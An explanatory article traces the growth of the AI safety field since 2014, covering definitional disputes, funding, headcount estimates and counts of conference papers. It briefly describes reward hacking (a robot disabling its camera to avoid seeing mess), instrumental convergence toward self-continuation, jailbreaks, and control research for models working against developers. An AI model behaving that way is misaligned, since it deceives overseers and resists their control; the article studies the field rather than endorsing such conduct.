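# The growth of the AI safety research community since the mid-2010s

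## What is the AI safety research community, and what was it in the mid-2010s?

The AI safety research community is a loose network of researchers, organisations, training programmes and local groups whose members try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially advanced ones. In the mid-2010s it consisted of a few dozen people at a handful of institutes. A 2025 count found the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. Such figures depend heavily on who counts as a member, and researchers disagree about that.

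Most AI safety work is technical research, governance or field-building. Technical AI safety is research on the AI systems themselves, including alignment (making a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour). AI governance covers the laws, policies and institutions that control how people build and use AI. Field-building aims to enlarge or improve the field, such as by running courses, student groups, fellowships and grant programmes.

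*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a survey that counted papers, divides the field differently, into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy. This scheme leaves out field-building, which produces few papers. It also counts ethics as part of the field, and much of the disagreement is about whether it should be.

### Why people disagree about the boundary

Researchers disagree mainly about which harms AI safety covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguished three definitions that safety researchers use. The broadest includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so it covers work on biased algorithms as well as work on human extinction. A narrower definition restricts the field to catastrophes, mainly from future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in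 engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. This definition would exclude philosophical arguments about why an advanced AI might seek power, as well as proposals to license large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the widest definition of AI safety. They think it explains why philosophical work on power-seeking and technical work on detecting anomalous inputs belong to one field, since both aim to reduce harm. They also argue that the boundary of a discipline affects who gets funding and whom policymakers consult, so a narrow one can shut out people whose work would reduce harm. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that tying safety to extinction may lead people who doubt the extinction scenarios to resist safety measures.

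Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, takes the opposite view. He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are projects that need different names. This objection has some force for anyone measuring the field, because a count that covers both projects will grow whenever either one does.

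AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the network behind more than 6,000 papers and found that links formed mainly within each field, with fragile connections between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 papers from the two fields, and 95.4% fell into a category they call disengagement. This figure makes the divide sound worse than it is, because the category includes papers that never mention the other field, even if they have little reason to, such as a paper on image classifiers.

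In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. On this account, doing safety research is neither necessary nor sufficient for belonging to the community.

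### How counts draw the line

Counts of the community are based on employment, papers or membership. A count by employment adds up the staff of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are harder to count because most of their employees do other work, so the counter has to guess how many work on safety.

Counting AI safety papers requires a written definition, and Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published a detailed one. It covers research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" and cause as little unwanted harm as possible in use. Work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment, and the monitoring and control of AI systems ordinarily qualifies. Research agendas, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, and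 most work on privacy-preserving machine learning do not, and public policy research is less likely to. Georgetown analysts used this definition to label articles by hand, and ETO then built a classifier to reproduce their labels and ran it on English-language AI articles. ETO deliberately made the definition broad and asks readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates.

Other written definitions are narrower. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study of three leading machine-learning conferences, classes adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs an attacker designed to mislead a model) as safety but puts truthfulness, reliability and fairness in separate classes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is narrower still, covering research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human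 extinction, and on which kinds of research could make one less likely.

Membership is the loosest test of who belongs to the community, since it includes people who join a student group, a city group or an online forum, whatever their job.

The three tests give different answers for three fairly typical people:

| | Employed at a self-described safety organisation | Writes papers that fit ETO's definition | Belongs to a safety group or forum |
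|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a frontier lab | Only if the count includes the lab's safety staff | Usually, if the lab publishes the work | Often |
| University researcher on robustness who never uses the label "AI safety" | No | Yes | No |
| Organiser of a student group | Rarely | No | Yes |

The totals depend most on whether university researchers are counted. *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, which is ordinary reliability work. This is partly because "robust" was one of the search terms. Still, the result suggests that if safety papers are defined broadly, people with no tie to any safety organisation could make up much of the field, and that a headcount by employer would miss nearly all of them.

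A paper count leaves out an organiser who runs a reading group but publishes no papers, even if the group later sends several students into research. Whether the count includes a lab researcher can depend on their employer's publication policy.

### The starting point, 2014–2016

Few of these complications existed in 2014, because there was little to count. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 compilation of dated events in the field's history, lists only five events for 2005 to 2012 and 27 for 2013 to 2016, excluding grants. It warns that these totals partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched.

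Two of the older institutes mattered most. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was co-founded by Yudkowsky in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, though *A genealogy of AI safety* dates its founding to 2005. In 2013 MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics, including decision theory, to try to understand an idealised reasoning agent before anyone built a real one. Researchers call this work agent foundations. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened at Oxford in 2005, studied large-scale risks to humanity more broadly.

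Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the best-known statement of the concern. Much of its argument rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with quite different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. Together, the two claims imply that a highly capable system with a slightly wrong goal could compete with people for what both need. Critics dispute the premises, but the book became a common introduction to the field. Ahmed and colleagues' sketch of a typical recruit, an invented computer science student, includes a student group with *Superintelligence* on its reading list.

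Many of the early readers came from two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The rationalist community centres on LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky started in 2009 for discussing how to reason well and avoid predictable errors. It was interested in AI risk from the start, and supplied many of the first arguments, some of the first researchers, and a place to argue about ideas that few journals would have published. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some of them came to think that protecting the long-run future was among the best options, a position called longtermism, and they saw advanced AI as one of the larger threats to that future. Effective altruism supplied donors, and its career advice steered graduates towards working on AI risk.

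How much the field owes to the two movements depends on how the field is defined. A LessWrong post, *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), says that AI safety emerged from these movements and that they made the first significant efforts to build it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field further back, to safety engineering and the ethics of technology, although it too places the formal beginnings in the mid-2010s. The post seems right about the community that worries about advanced AI, but it describes robustness research poorly, because that research had its own history in computer science and engineering.

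The two groups met from 2 to 5 January 2015 at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, held by the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit in Boston. The organisers invited AI researchers from universities and industry, along with experts in economics, law and ethics (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). They kept the press out and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. It came with a list of research priorities broad enough to include forecasting the labour market.

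CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported more than 70 signatories by 11 January. They included the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, the president of the main American AI association, and all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. The announcement calls only three signatories "AI safety researchers": Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser. The letter was important because the others included established computer scientists, who were now publicly supporting a concern that had mostly belonged to outsiders. But signing committed them to little, since the letter asked for beneficial AI in general and did not require them to accept Bostrom's argument.

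Within days of the conference, Elon Musk, who had attended, gave $10 million for a research programme under the Future of Life Institute, most of it for technical work, as CSER (2015) announced on 15 January. On 1 July, Tegmark named the first 37 teams in *And the winners are…* (2015). Reviewers had picked them from almost 300 proposals, and they were to share about $7 million over three years, or roughly $190,000 a team. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, contributed $1,186,000 of that, about a sixth. FHI and the Cambridge centre together received £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The university expected the grant to make FHI the world's largest research institute on its subject, which suggests how small the field was.

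OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk among its founders, and set out both to build advanced AI and to make it safe. That combination did much to establish the role of safety researcher at a frontier AI company, which later made the field's researchers harder to count. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which gave alignment research a base in a leading computer science department. Open Philanthropy backed it with $5.6 million over two years. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The 2015 figure matches its contribution to the Future of Life Institute's programme, and the CHAI grant could account for most of the 2016 figure, so a single decision by one funder could change the whole field's budget.

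"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016 by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It describes five problems, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions mention only dirt (negative side effects). It might switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). People cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from limited feedback (scalable oversight). It should not experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

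Machine-learning researchers could work on all five problems with existing systems, whatever they thought of superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. It also made the field's boundary harder to draw, since people who had never heard of MIRI were already working on exploration and distributional shift. ETO's rules ordinarily exclude research agendas, so the paper itself might well not count as AI safety research.

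Research on AI governance was much less developed. The 2015 grants covered law and policy, among other subjects, but Juric and colleagues found no significant volume of AI policy papers before 2018.

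## How many people work on AI safety?

The fullest count so far is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025. He estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting part-time workers as fractions of one. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated a total of 400 FTEs, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

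McAleese's two totals are better evidence of the field's size than of its growth. The total almost tripled in three years, but in 2025 he listed more organisations and credited some of those already on the list with far more staff.

### How McAleese counted

For the 2022 count, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded work on biased algorithms and self-driving cars. He listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, using staff pages, LinkedIn, published work and, in some cases, what people there told him. He then looked up everyone who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. This added about 80 people, including independent researchers, academics and participants in training programmes.

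In 2025 McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. Ryan Kidd of MATS, which runs a research fellowship, also shared a list. For each organisation, McAleese looked at its website's team page, LinkedIn and output, then settled on a number of people, which he calls an intuitive guess. He did not do a similar search for unaffiliated researchers, though he has said he might add an "other" category for people his list misses.

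The technical dataset has 629 FTEs, of whom 604 are at organisations that were still active in 2025. The first version listed Apart Research, which runs hackathons and research projects, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. After a reader noticed the mistake, McAleese replaced the two entries with a single entry of 30, which lowered the active total from 620. The non-technical dataset has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, although the table in the post shows only 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

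These slips change the total by only a few per cent, but the guesses matter more. Most of the technical organisations are small (38 of the 66 active ones have five FTEs or fewer), so being wrong by two or three people at each would add up.

### Where they work

These are the largest employers when the technical and non-technical tables are combined:

| Employer | What it is | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
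|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests advanced models | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office | EU body that oversees AI rules | – | 50 |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | 40 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier lab | 30 | 10 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Research institute | – | 40 |
| METR | Non-profit that evaluates models | 31 | – |
| Apart Research | Non-profit that runs hackathons and research projects | 30 | – |
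| Goodfire | Interpretability company | 29 | – |

The top two did not exist in 2022. Together with the American government's centre for AI standards, which McAleese estimates at 10 FTEs, they account for 135, about an eighth of the field. Governments had almost no AI safety staff when the 2022 count came out.

The biggest technical category, with 200 FTEs, is a miscellaneous one that includes scalable oversight, robustness and work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Interpretability has 122 FTEs, almost a third of them at Anthropic. In McAleese's own data, evaluations ranks third by staff, with 100 FTEs, all at the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research. He instead names safety research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as one of the top three, which is correct by number of organisations, though it has only 87 FTEs.

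Agent foundations, the mathematical work that MIRI took up in 2013, has shrunk to very few people in this count. Its 18 FTEs include 10 for MIRI, which McAleese treats as having closed as a research organisation in 2024. The non-technical table also lists MIRI, as an advocacy group with five FTEs. In that table, governance bodies have 223 FTEs, research groups 161 and advocacy groups 79.

The technical table includes some people who are not researchers in the usual sense. It lists 20 FTEs at MATS, for example, but much of their work is training newcomers, which is field-building. McAleese has no separate category for field-building, so some of it is counted in the technical total and some is probably not counted at all.

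### How fast has the field grown?

The number of people working on AI safety grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or 40% a year. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, and non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. Each yearly rate is the ratio of the later count to the earlier one, raised to the power of one over the number of years, with one then subtracted.

McAleese's own rates are lower. He fitted curves to the number of organisations and FTEs in each year from 2010 to 2025. For technical work he used an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year, and got 24% a year for organisations and 21% for FTEs. For non-technical work he fitted a straight line and reported about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling, and the 30% must be some kind of average.

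The 21% figure is lower than the 26% partly because the fitted curve covers fifteen years, including a slow decade before 2020, while the 26% covers only the last three. It is also lower because McAleese gave every organisation its 2025 staff count for every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety FTEs in the table and opened in 2010, so the dataset has 30 people doing safety research there in 2010. McAleese confirmed this in the comments after a reader who had been around in 2015 said the figure of about 50 for that year was too high and that his own guess would have been at most 30.

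The estimate uses the same headcount for an organisation in every year since its founding, which raises the early figures and flattens the curve. Hiring at an existing organisation never appears as growth, so the total can rise only when someone founds a new one. For example, the estimate lists Anthropic at 40 FTEs in both 2021, its first year, and 2025.

In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew in a straight line to its current size. Applying both assumptions to the 2025 technical table shows how much depends on the choice:

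| | Current staff in every year | Growth from one FTE in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs in 2015 | 56 | about 25 |
| FTEs in 2016 | 108 | about 33 |
| FTEs in 2022 | 386 | about 160 |
| FTEs in 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Yearly growth, 2015–2025 | 27% | 37% |
| Yearly growth, 2022–2025 | 16% | 56% |

Straight-line growth fits the reader's memory of 2015 much better. It is probably wrong for recent years because, as McAleese points out, a well-funded new organisation may hire most of its staff in the first year or two and then stop. The 2022 estimate of 300 lies between the two columns, which is some reason to trust the 26%. The choice matters less over the full decade. Technical staff grew by roughly 27% to 37% a year, faster than the 21% that people usually quote from the post.

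Another reader noticed that McAleese's figure for 2016 rose from under 50 in his old post to over 100 in the new one. The reader suggested that McAleese keeps finding people who had already been working on safety for years, so the current figure could be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but also pointed to his change of method. The table above suggests that the change of method explains most of the increase, since the new data give about 33 for 2016 under the old assumption. The upward revision is therefore weak evidence that he is missing people now, but there is better evidence below.

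A third reader thought the curves were starting to level off in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the count of the year's new organisations was incomplete. His table lists 15 technical organisations founded in 2024 and five in 2025. New groups are also hard to find until they have a website, so a count like this will nearly always understate growth in the latest year.

The rise in non-technical staff, from 100 to 500, is the least reliable of these comparisons. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table, about three times McAleese's 2022 count for the whole non-technical field. Some of them have hired since, but his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, rose from 4 FTEs in 2022 to 25 in 2025, and its safety work is unlikely to have grown sixfold. In 2022 McAleese had cut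 some of his non-technical numbers after a commenter argued that several of the listed institutes did little work on AI safety, but he used the larger numbers again in 2025.

He also found that the number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar grew from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so the increase includes people who were already studying technology policy and adopted a newly popular term.

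The firmest evidence of growth is that about 440 of the 1,100 FTEs are at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Some of those people will have moved from older organisations, but they left jobs that others could fill, and most of the older organisations are still open (only three in the technical table have closed).

In his November 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd says that research talent in the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to be a MATS fellow grow by 80%. The first figure is close to McAleese's but does little to confirm it, because Kidd had given McAleese data for the count and his post links to the result.

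### Who is missing, and who should not be there

The most serious objection to this count came from a researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The researcher wrote that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and presented them as the people working on AI safety. The count therefore leaves out academics who don't call their work AI safety, and it includes some employees who do other work. The researcher expected the omission of academics to be a much larger error.

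McAleese accepted this and gave an example of someone his count leaves out: a self-described language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

Nobody in the discussion estimated how many academics work partly on AI safety. They are hard to include in a headcount because someone would have to decide what fraction of each professor's or doctoral student's time counts as safety work.

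The same researcher said that the list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety organisations. The technical table has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The non-technical table has more, including Concordia AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. McAleese asked for names to add. He had searched in English, which helps explain the gap, since such a search finds organisations that write in English about AI safety, and these are mostly in Britain and America. Readers also named Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations as missing policy groups, and one thought the list lacked dozens of organisations.

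People who could check McAleese's estimates against their own workplace sometimes found large errors. He estimated that CHAI had 10 technical FTEs, but a researcher there put the number at 18. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while he had estimated 30. These undercounts are the best reason to think his technical total is too low, although people are more likely to write in when their own group looks too small.

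The non-technical estimates, by contrast, seem to overcount. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 full-time-equivalent staff worked on questions specific to governing very advanced AI, while the rest studied AI ethics and the humanities more widely. The researcher thought the same was probably true of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British group that studies the social effects of AI. McAleese said he had tried to guess what fraction of each institute's staff worked on safety and might have guessed too high.

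Whether this is an overcount depends on how AI safety is defined. On the broad view that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, research on unfair algorithms is safety work, and all 25 people might belong. But then McAleese should also count many university ethics groups that he leaves out. He in effect uses a narrow definition for technical work and a wider one for policy, which makes his technical and policy counts hard to compare.

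McAleese also treats frontier labs unevenly. His non-technical table lists 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for Anthropic, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is in neither the technical nor the non-technical table. The Leverhulme researcher could see a case for including all the labs or none. McAleese said he would add more of them. He had estimated technical staff by reading each lab's research agenda and published work and judging how many full-time people it would take. This method misses safety work that labs don't disclose and engineers who do some safety work as part of another job.

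### Other counts

Before 2022, most estimates were round numbers from people who knew the field. A Vox article put the number of technical researchers at about 50 in 2020. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that about ten groups had about ten researchers each, or about 100 in total, up from 30 in 2017. Other estimates that year were 150 and 100 to 200. McAleese's estimate of 300 was higher than all of these, partly because he listed more organisations. If Todd was right, reaching 600 by 2025 would mean growth of 82% a year. The starting number is as uncertain as the current one and affects the growth rate just as much.

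80,000 Hours first estimated that 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. The estimate came from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. A reader who checked the database found that it lacked several well-known alignment researchers and whole organisations, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The charity then raised its estimate to 400 full-time equivalents in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023). McAleese's total for 2022 was also 400.

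The charity has since said that only "a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI. This group is wider than Hilton's, as it includes others such as people who worry that a small group could use AI to seize power. The figure is also a number of people, while McAleese's is in full-time equivalents. Still, it is two or three times McAleese's total, and the difference gives some idea of how many people his list of organisations might leave out.

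No count of the whole field seems to have appeared in 2026, but there is one for the labs. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to tell the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how many people they had working on safety, she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to find out. She reported the results in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

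Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. Anthropic had 119 of them. Glass.ai's count included fellows on temporary contracts, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and people who had taken part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. It also included people working to keep models secure or to prevent harm to users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low, but would not supply their own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

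McAleese's figure for three of the same labs was 105 FTEs, including technical and non-technical staff. Glass.ai's total is more than three times as high. Six months of hiring and the addition of xAI explain some of the difference, and Glass.ai's wider definition probably explains more. Replacing McAleese's figure for these labs with Glass.ai's would bring his total for the field to about 1,370.

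This substitution is rough, because the 373 includes people McAleese would not count, such as bug hunters. But he did underestimate the labs. Even if only a third of the people Glass.ai counted do the kind of research he had in mind, that is about 125 people, compared with the 85 technical FTEs he lists for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Is capabilities work growing faster?

One reader of McAleese's post argued that the workforce in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, grows by 30% to 40% a year, well above the 21% for technical safety. The reader's evidence was that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled their staff, and that the number of machine-learning papers doubles roughly every two years.

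These figures imply different annual growth rates. Doubling every two years is 41% a year, tripling in four years is 32%, and OpenAI's growth is closer to 80%. Company headcounts include salespeople, lawyers and support staff, and labs that sell products hire a lot of them as revenue rises.

The bigger problem is that the 21% comes from a dataset in which existing organisations never grow, while the capabilities figures come from organisations growing. The decade-long rates in the table above, 27% to 37%, overlap with the reader's 30% to 40%. So McAleese's data do not show whether safety is falling behind or catching up in percentage terms.

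The gap in absolute numbers is much clearer. Todd put the number of capabilities researchers at more than 100,000 in 2022, or about 90 for every person in McAleese's 2025 total for safety. McAleese thinks the number is far lower, since he would count only those who advance the state of the art. Within the labs alone, Glass.ai found about one safety worker for every 30 employees. If safety and capabilities research grew at the same rate, the gap in headcount would keep widening even though the ratio stayed the same.

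Readers also compared the field with other large efforts. One noted that Britain alone had 690,900 full-time jobs in green industries in 2023, though another objected that most of those are not research jobs. McAleese preferred to compare it with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the ITER fusion experiment, which had about 2,000 scientists and engineers. He took those numbers from ChatGPT with web search, so they are approximate. He concluded that a few thousand people can make progress on a major technical problem. The first reader replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

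### A reasonable range

The low estimate for September 2025 is about 850 FTEs. It includes all 604 of McAleese's technical staff but only half of his non-technical total, assuming that many people at broad institutes and government offices work on other questions. Halving is a guess, and a fairly harsh one, since the Leverhulme Centre is probably among the most overcounted organizations.

The high estimate is about 1,600. It uses Glass.ai's number for the labs and raises the rest of the technical total by half to allow for missing groups and undercounts like the one at CHAI. McAleese's estimate of 1,100 is nearer the bottom of this range, which seems right because most of the errors people have found in the technical count are omissions.

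If the field grew by 20% to 25% in the year to autumn 2026, it would have about 1,000 to 2,000 full-time equivalents. This estimate excludes academics who work on safety but have no tie to a safety organisation, as well as most of the 2,000 or more people expected to finish short research fellowships in 2026. Several thousand people probably spend a substantial part of their time on AI safety, though no one has made a list of them.

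## How fast has published AI safety research grown, and who writes it?

In 2026, about one in twelve papers accepted at ICLR and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, was about AI safety. In 2019, the figure for those two and NeurIPS, a third leading conference, was one in 300. Both figures come from a 2026 study that used a language model to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019. Most of the recent safety papers have no visible connection to a safety organisation or funder.

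| Year | Safety papers | Safety share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, partly because the conferences grew. They accepted more than four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, even without NeurIPS, while their acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%. If safety papers had remained at their 2019 share of accepted papers, there would have been about 40 in 2026. The 25-fold rise in that share is therefore the better measure of the growth in attention to the subject.

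The share grew by little more than one percentage point between 2019 and 2023, then by almost three points in 2024 alone. Growth since 2022 is a more reliable measure than growth since 2019, which starts from only nine papers. From 2022 to 2025, the yearly number of safety papers rose from 48 to 744, a 15-fold increase, while McAleese's estimate of technical staff only doubled. Either safety staff became far more productive, or most of the papers come from people he did not count.

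### How far to trust the conference count

The language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. A paper about a chatbot that invents facts would normally go under truthfulness, and one about biased lending under ethics. A paper that spans fairness and alignment counts towards only one of the two. The model then assigned every safety paper to one of 17 subfields and rated, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to the paper.

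A model that reads only titles and abstracts will miss safety work that appears deeper in a paper, and it may take an abstract's claims at face value. According to the LessWrong post *You should go to ML conferences*, hundreds of conference papers state safety concerns as part of their motivation, and a sentence of motivation takes little effort to write.

The study leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, another LessWrong post, gives some idea of how much. Its author started with about 350 safety papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, pick out those clearly about safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers, about three times the 1,320 in the conference study for 2020 to 2025, though the ratio is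 rough because the definitions differ. Readers pointed out that even this database lacked articles from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability work, and some from the website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish.

A separate count gives similar results for the conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, adding language-processing and ethics conferences to the three above. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Silva's shares for 2023 and 2024 were 1.5% and 4.0%, compared with 1.5% and 4.2% in the table. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both counts used very similar classes and models from the DeepSeek family, and 59% of Silva's papers came from the same three conferences.

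Silva checked the labels more thoroughly. An initial screen, which deliberately kept doubtful cases, flagged 3,172 papers as safety. A second reading kept only papers with safety as a main goal, which removed almost a third of them. Silva then had a model from another developer repeat both steps on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, but only 85% on whether that concern was a main goal. A human reviewer looked at 34 of the main-goal disagreements and sided with Silva's original model in 29. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the jump in 2024 appears both before and after the second reading.

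### From adversarial robustness to interpretability

Interpretability is the largest subfield in the three-conference study, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers (28%). Alignment training is second with 457, followed by adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Safeguards account for 199 papers and scalable oversight for 164.

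Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. There were only 105 safety papers in those three years, so robustness led with a few dozen papers at most and could have lost first place without shrinking.

Silva instead describes a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models. The studies probably disagree because they categorize research on image classifiers differently. Much of the older robustness research is about tricking these classifiers, and Silva counts it as reliability rather than safety. Without it, interpretability makes up a larger share of the early safety papers, and the later research on attacking chatbots looks like the new development.

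Papers on alignment training are harder to interpret as a sign of growing concern about safety. One of the main techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies then adopted it to make chatbots useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025 on the preprint server it searched, and attributes the rise to the method becoming standard practice. Some of the 457 papers on alignment training may therefore be ordinary product research that uses a technique from the safety field.

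Several topics that most worry the dedicated community hardly appear at these conferences. The study found nine papers on control, which aims to limit the damage a model could do if it were working against its developers, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them. It found 55 papers on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, or 2% of the total, although evaluators make up about a sixth of the technical staff in McAleese's count. Evaluators publish much of their work as reports, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

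Silva mainly criticizes published safety research for rarely discussing harm to people. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because Silva's definitions class most work on social bias as ethics. To account for this, Silva also checked the wording of 254 papers on race, regardless of how they were classified, and found only three that described racial harm in the language of safety.

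### Who writes the papers

The three-conference study compared each safety paper's front matter and acknowledgements with a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine papers (56%) were linked to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers whose full text could be retrieved in 2026 (16%).

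The 2019 share means very little by itself, because one paper more or less would change it by 11 percentage points. Across all years, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a verified connection. Without 2026, the figure is roughly 450 of 1,350, or a third. A fall from a third to 16% would be abrupt, since most of those earlier papers date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers describe the share as only slightly shrinking, so the 600 may have been counted using a looser test than the 150 for 2026, which makes the size of the fall less certain than its direction.

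The share in 2026 is low even after allowing for missing data. The researchers estimate that they overlooked about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the share from 16% to about 17%. If all 45 papers they could not retrieve had also come from tracked organisations, the share would be only 20%. Their list could be missing newer organisations too, but it would have to miss a great many for the share to be much higher.

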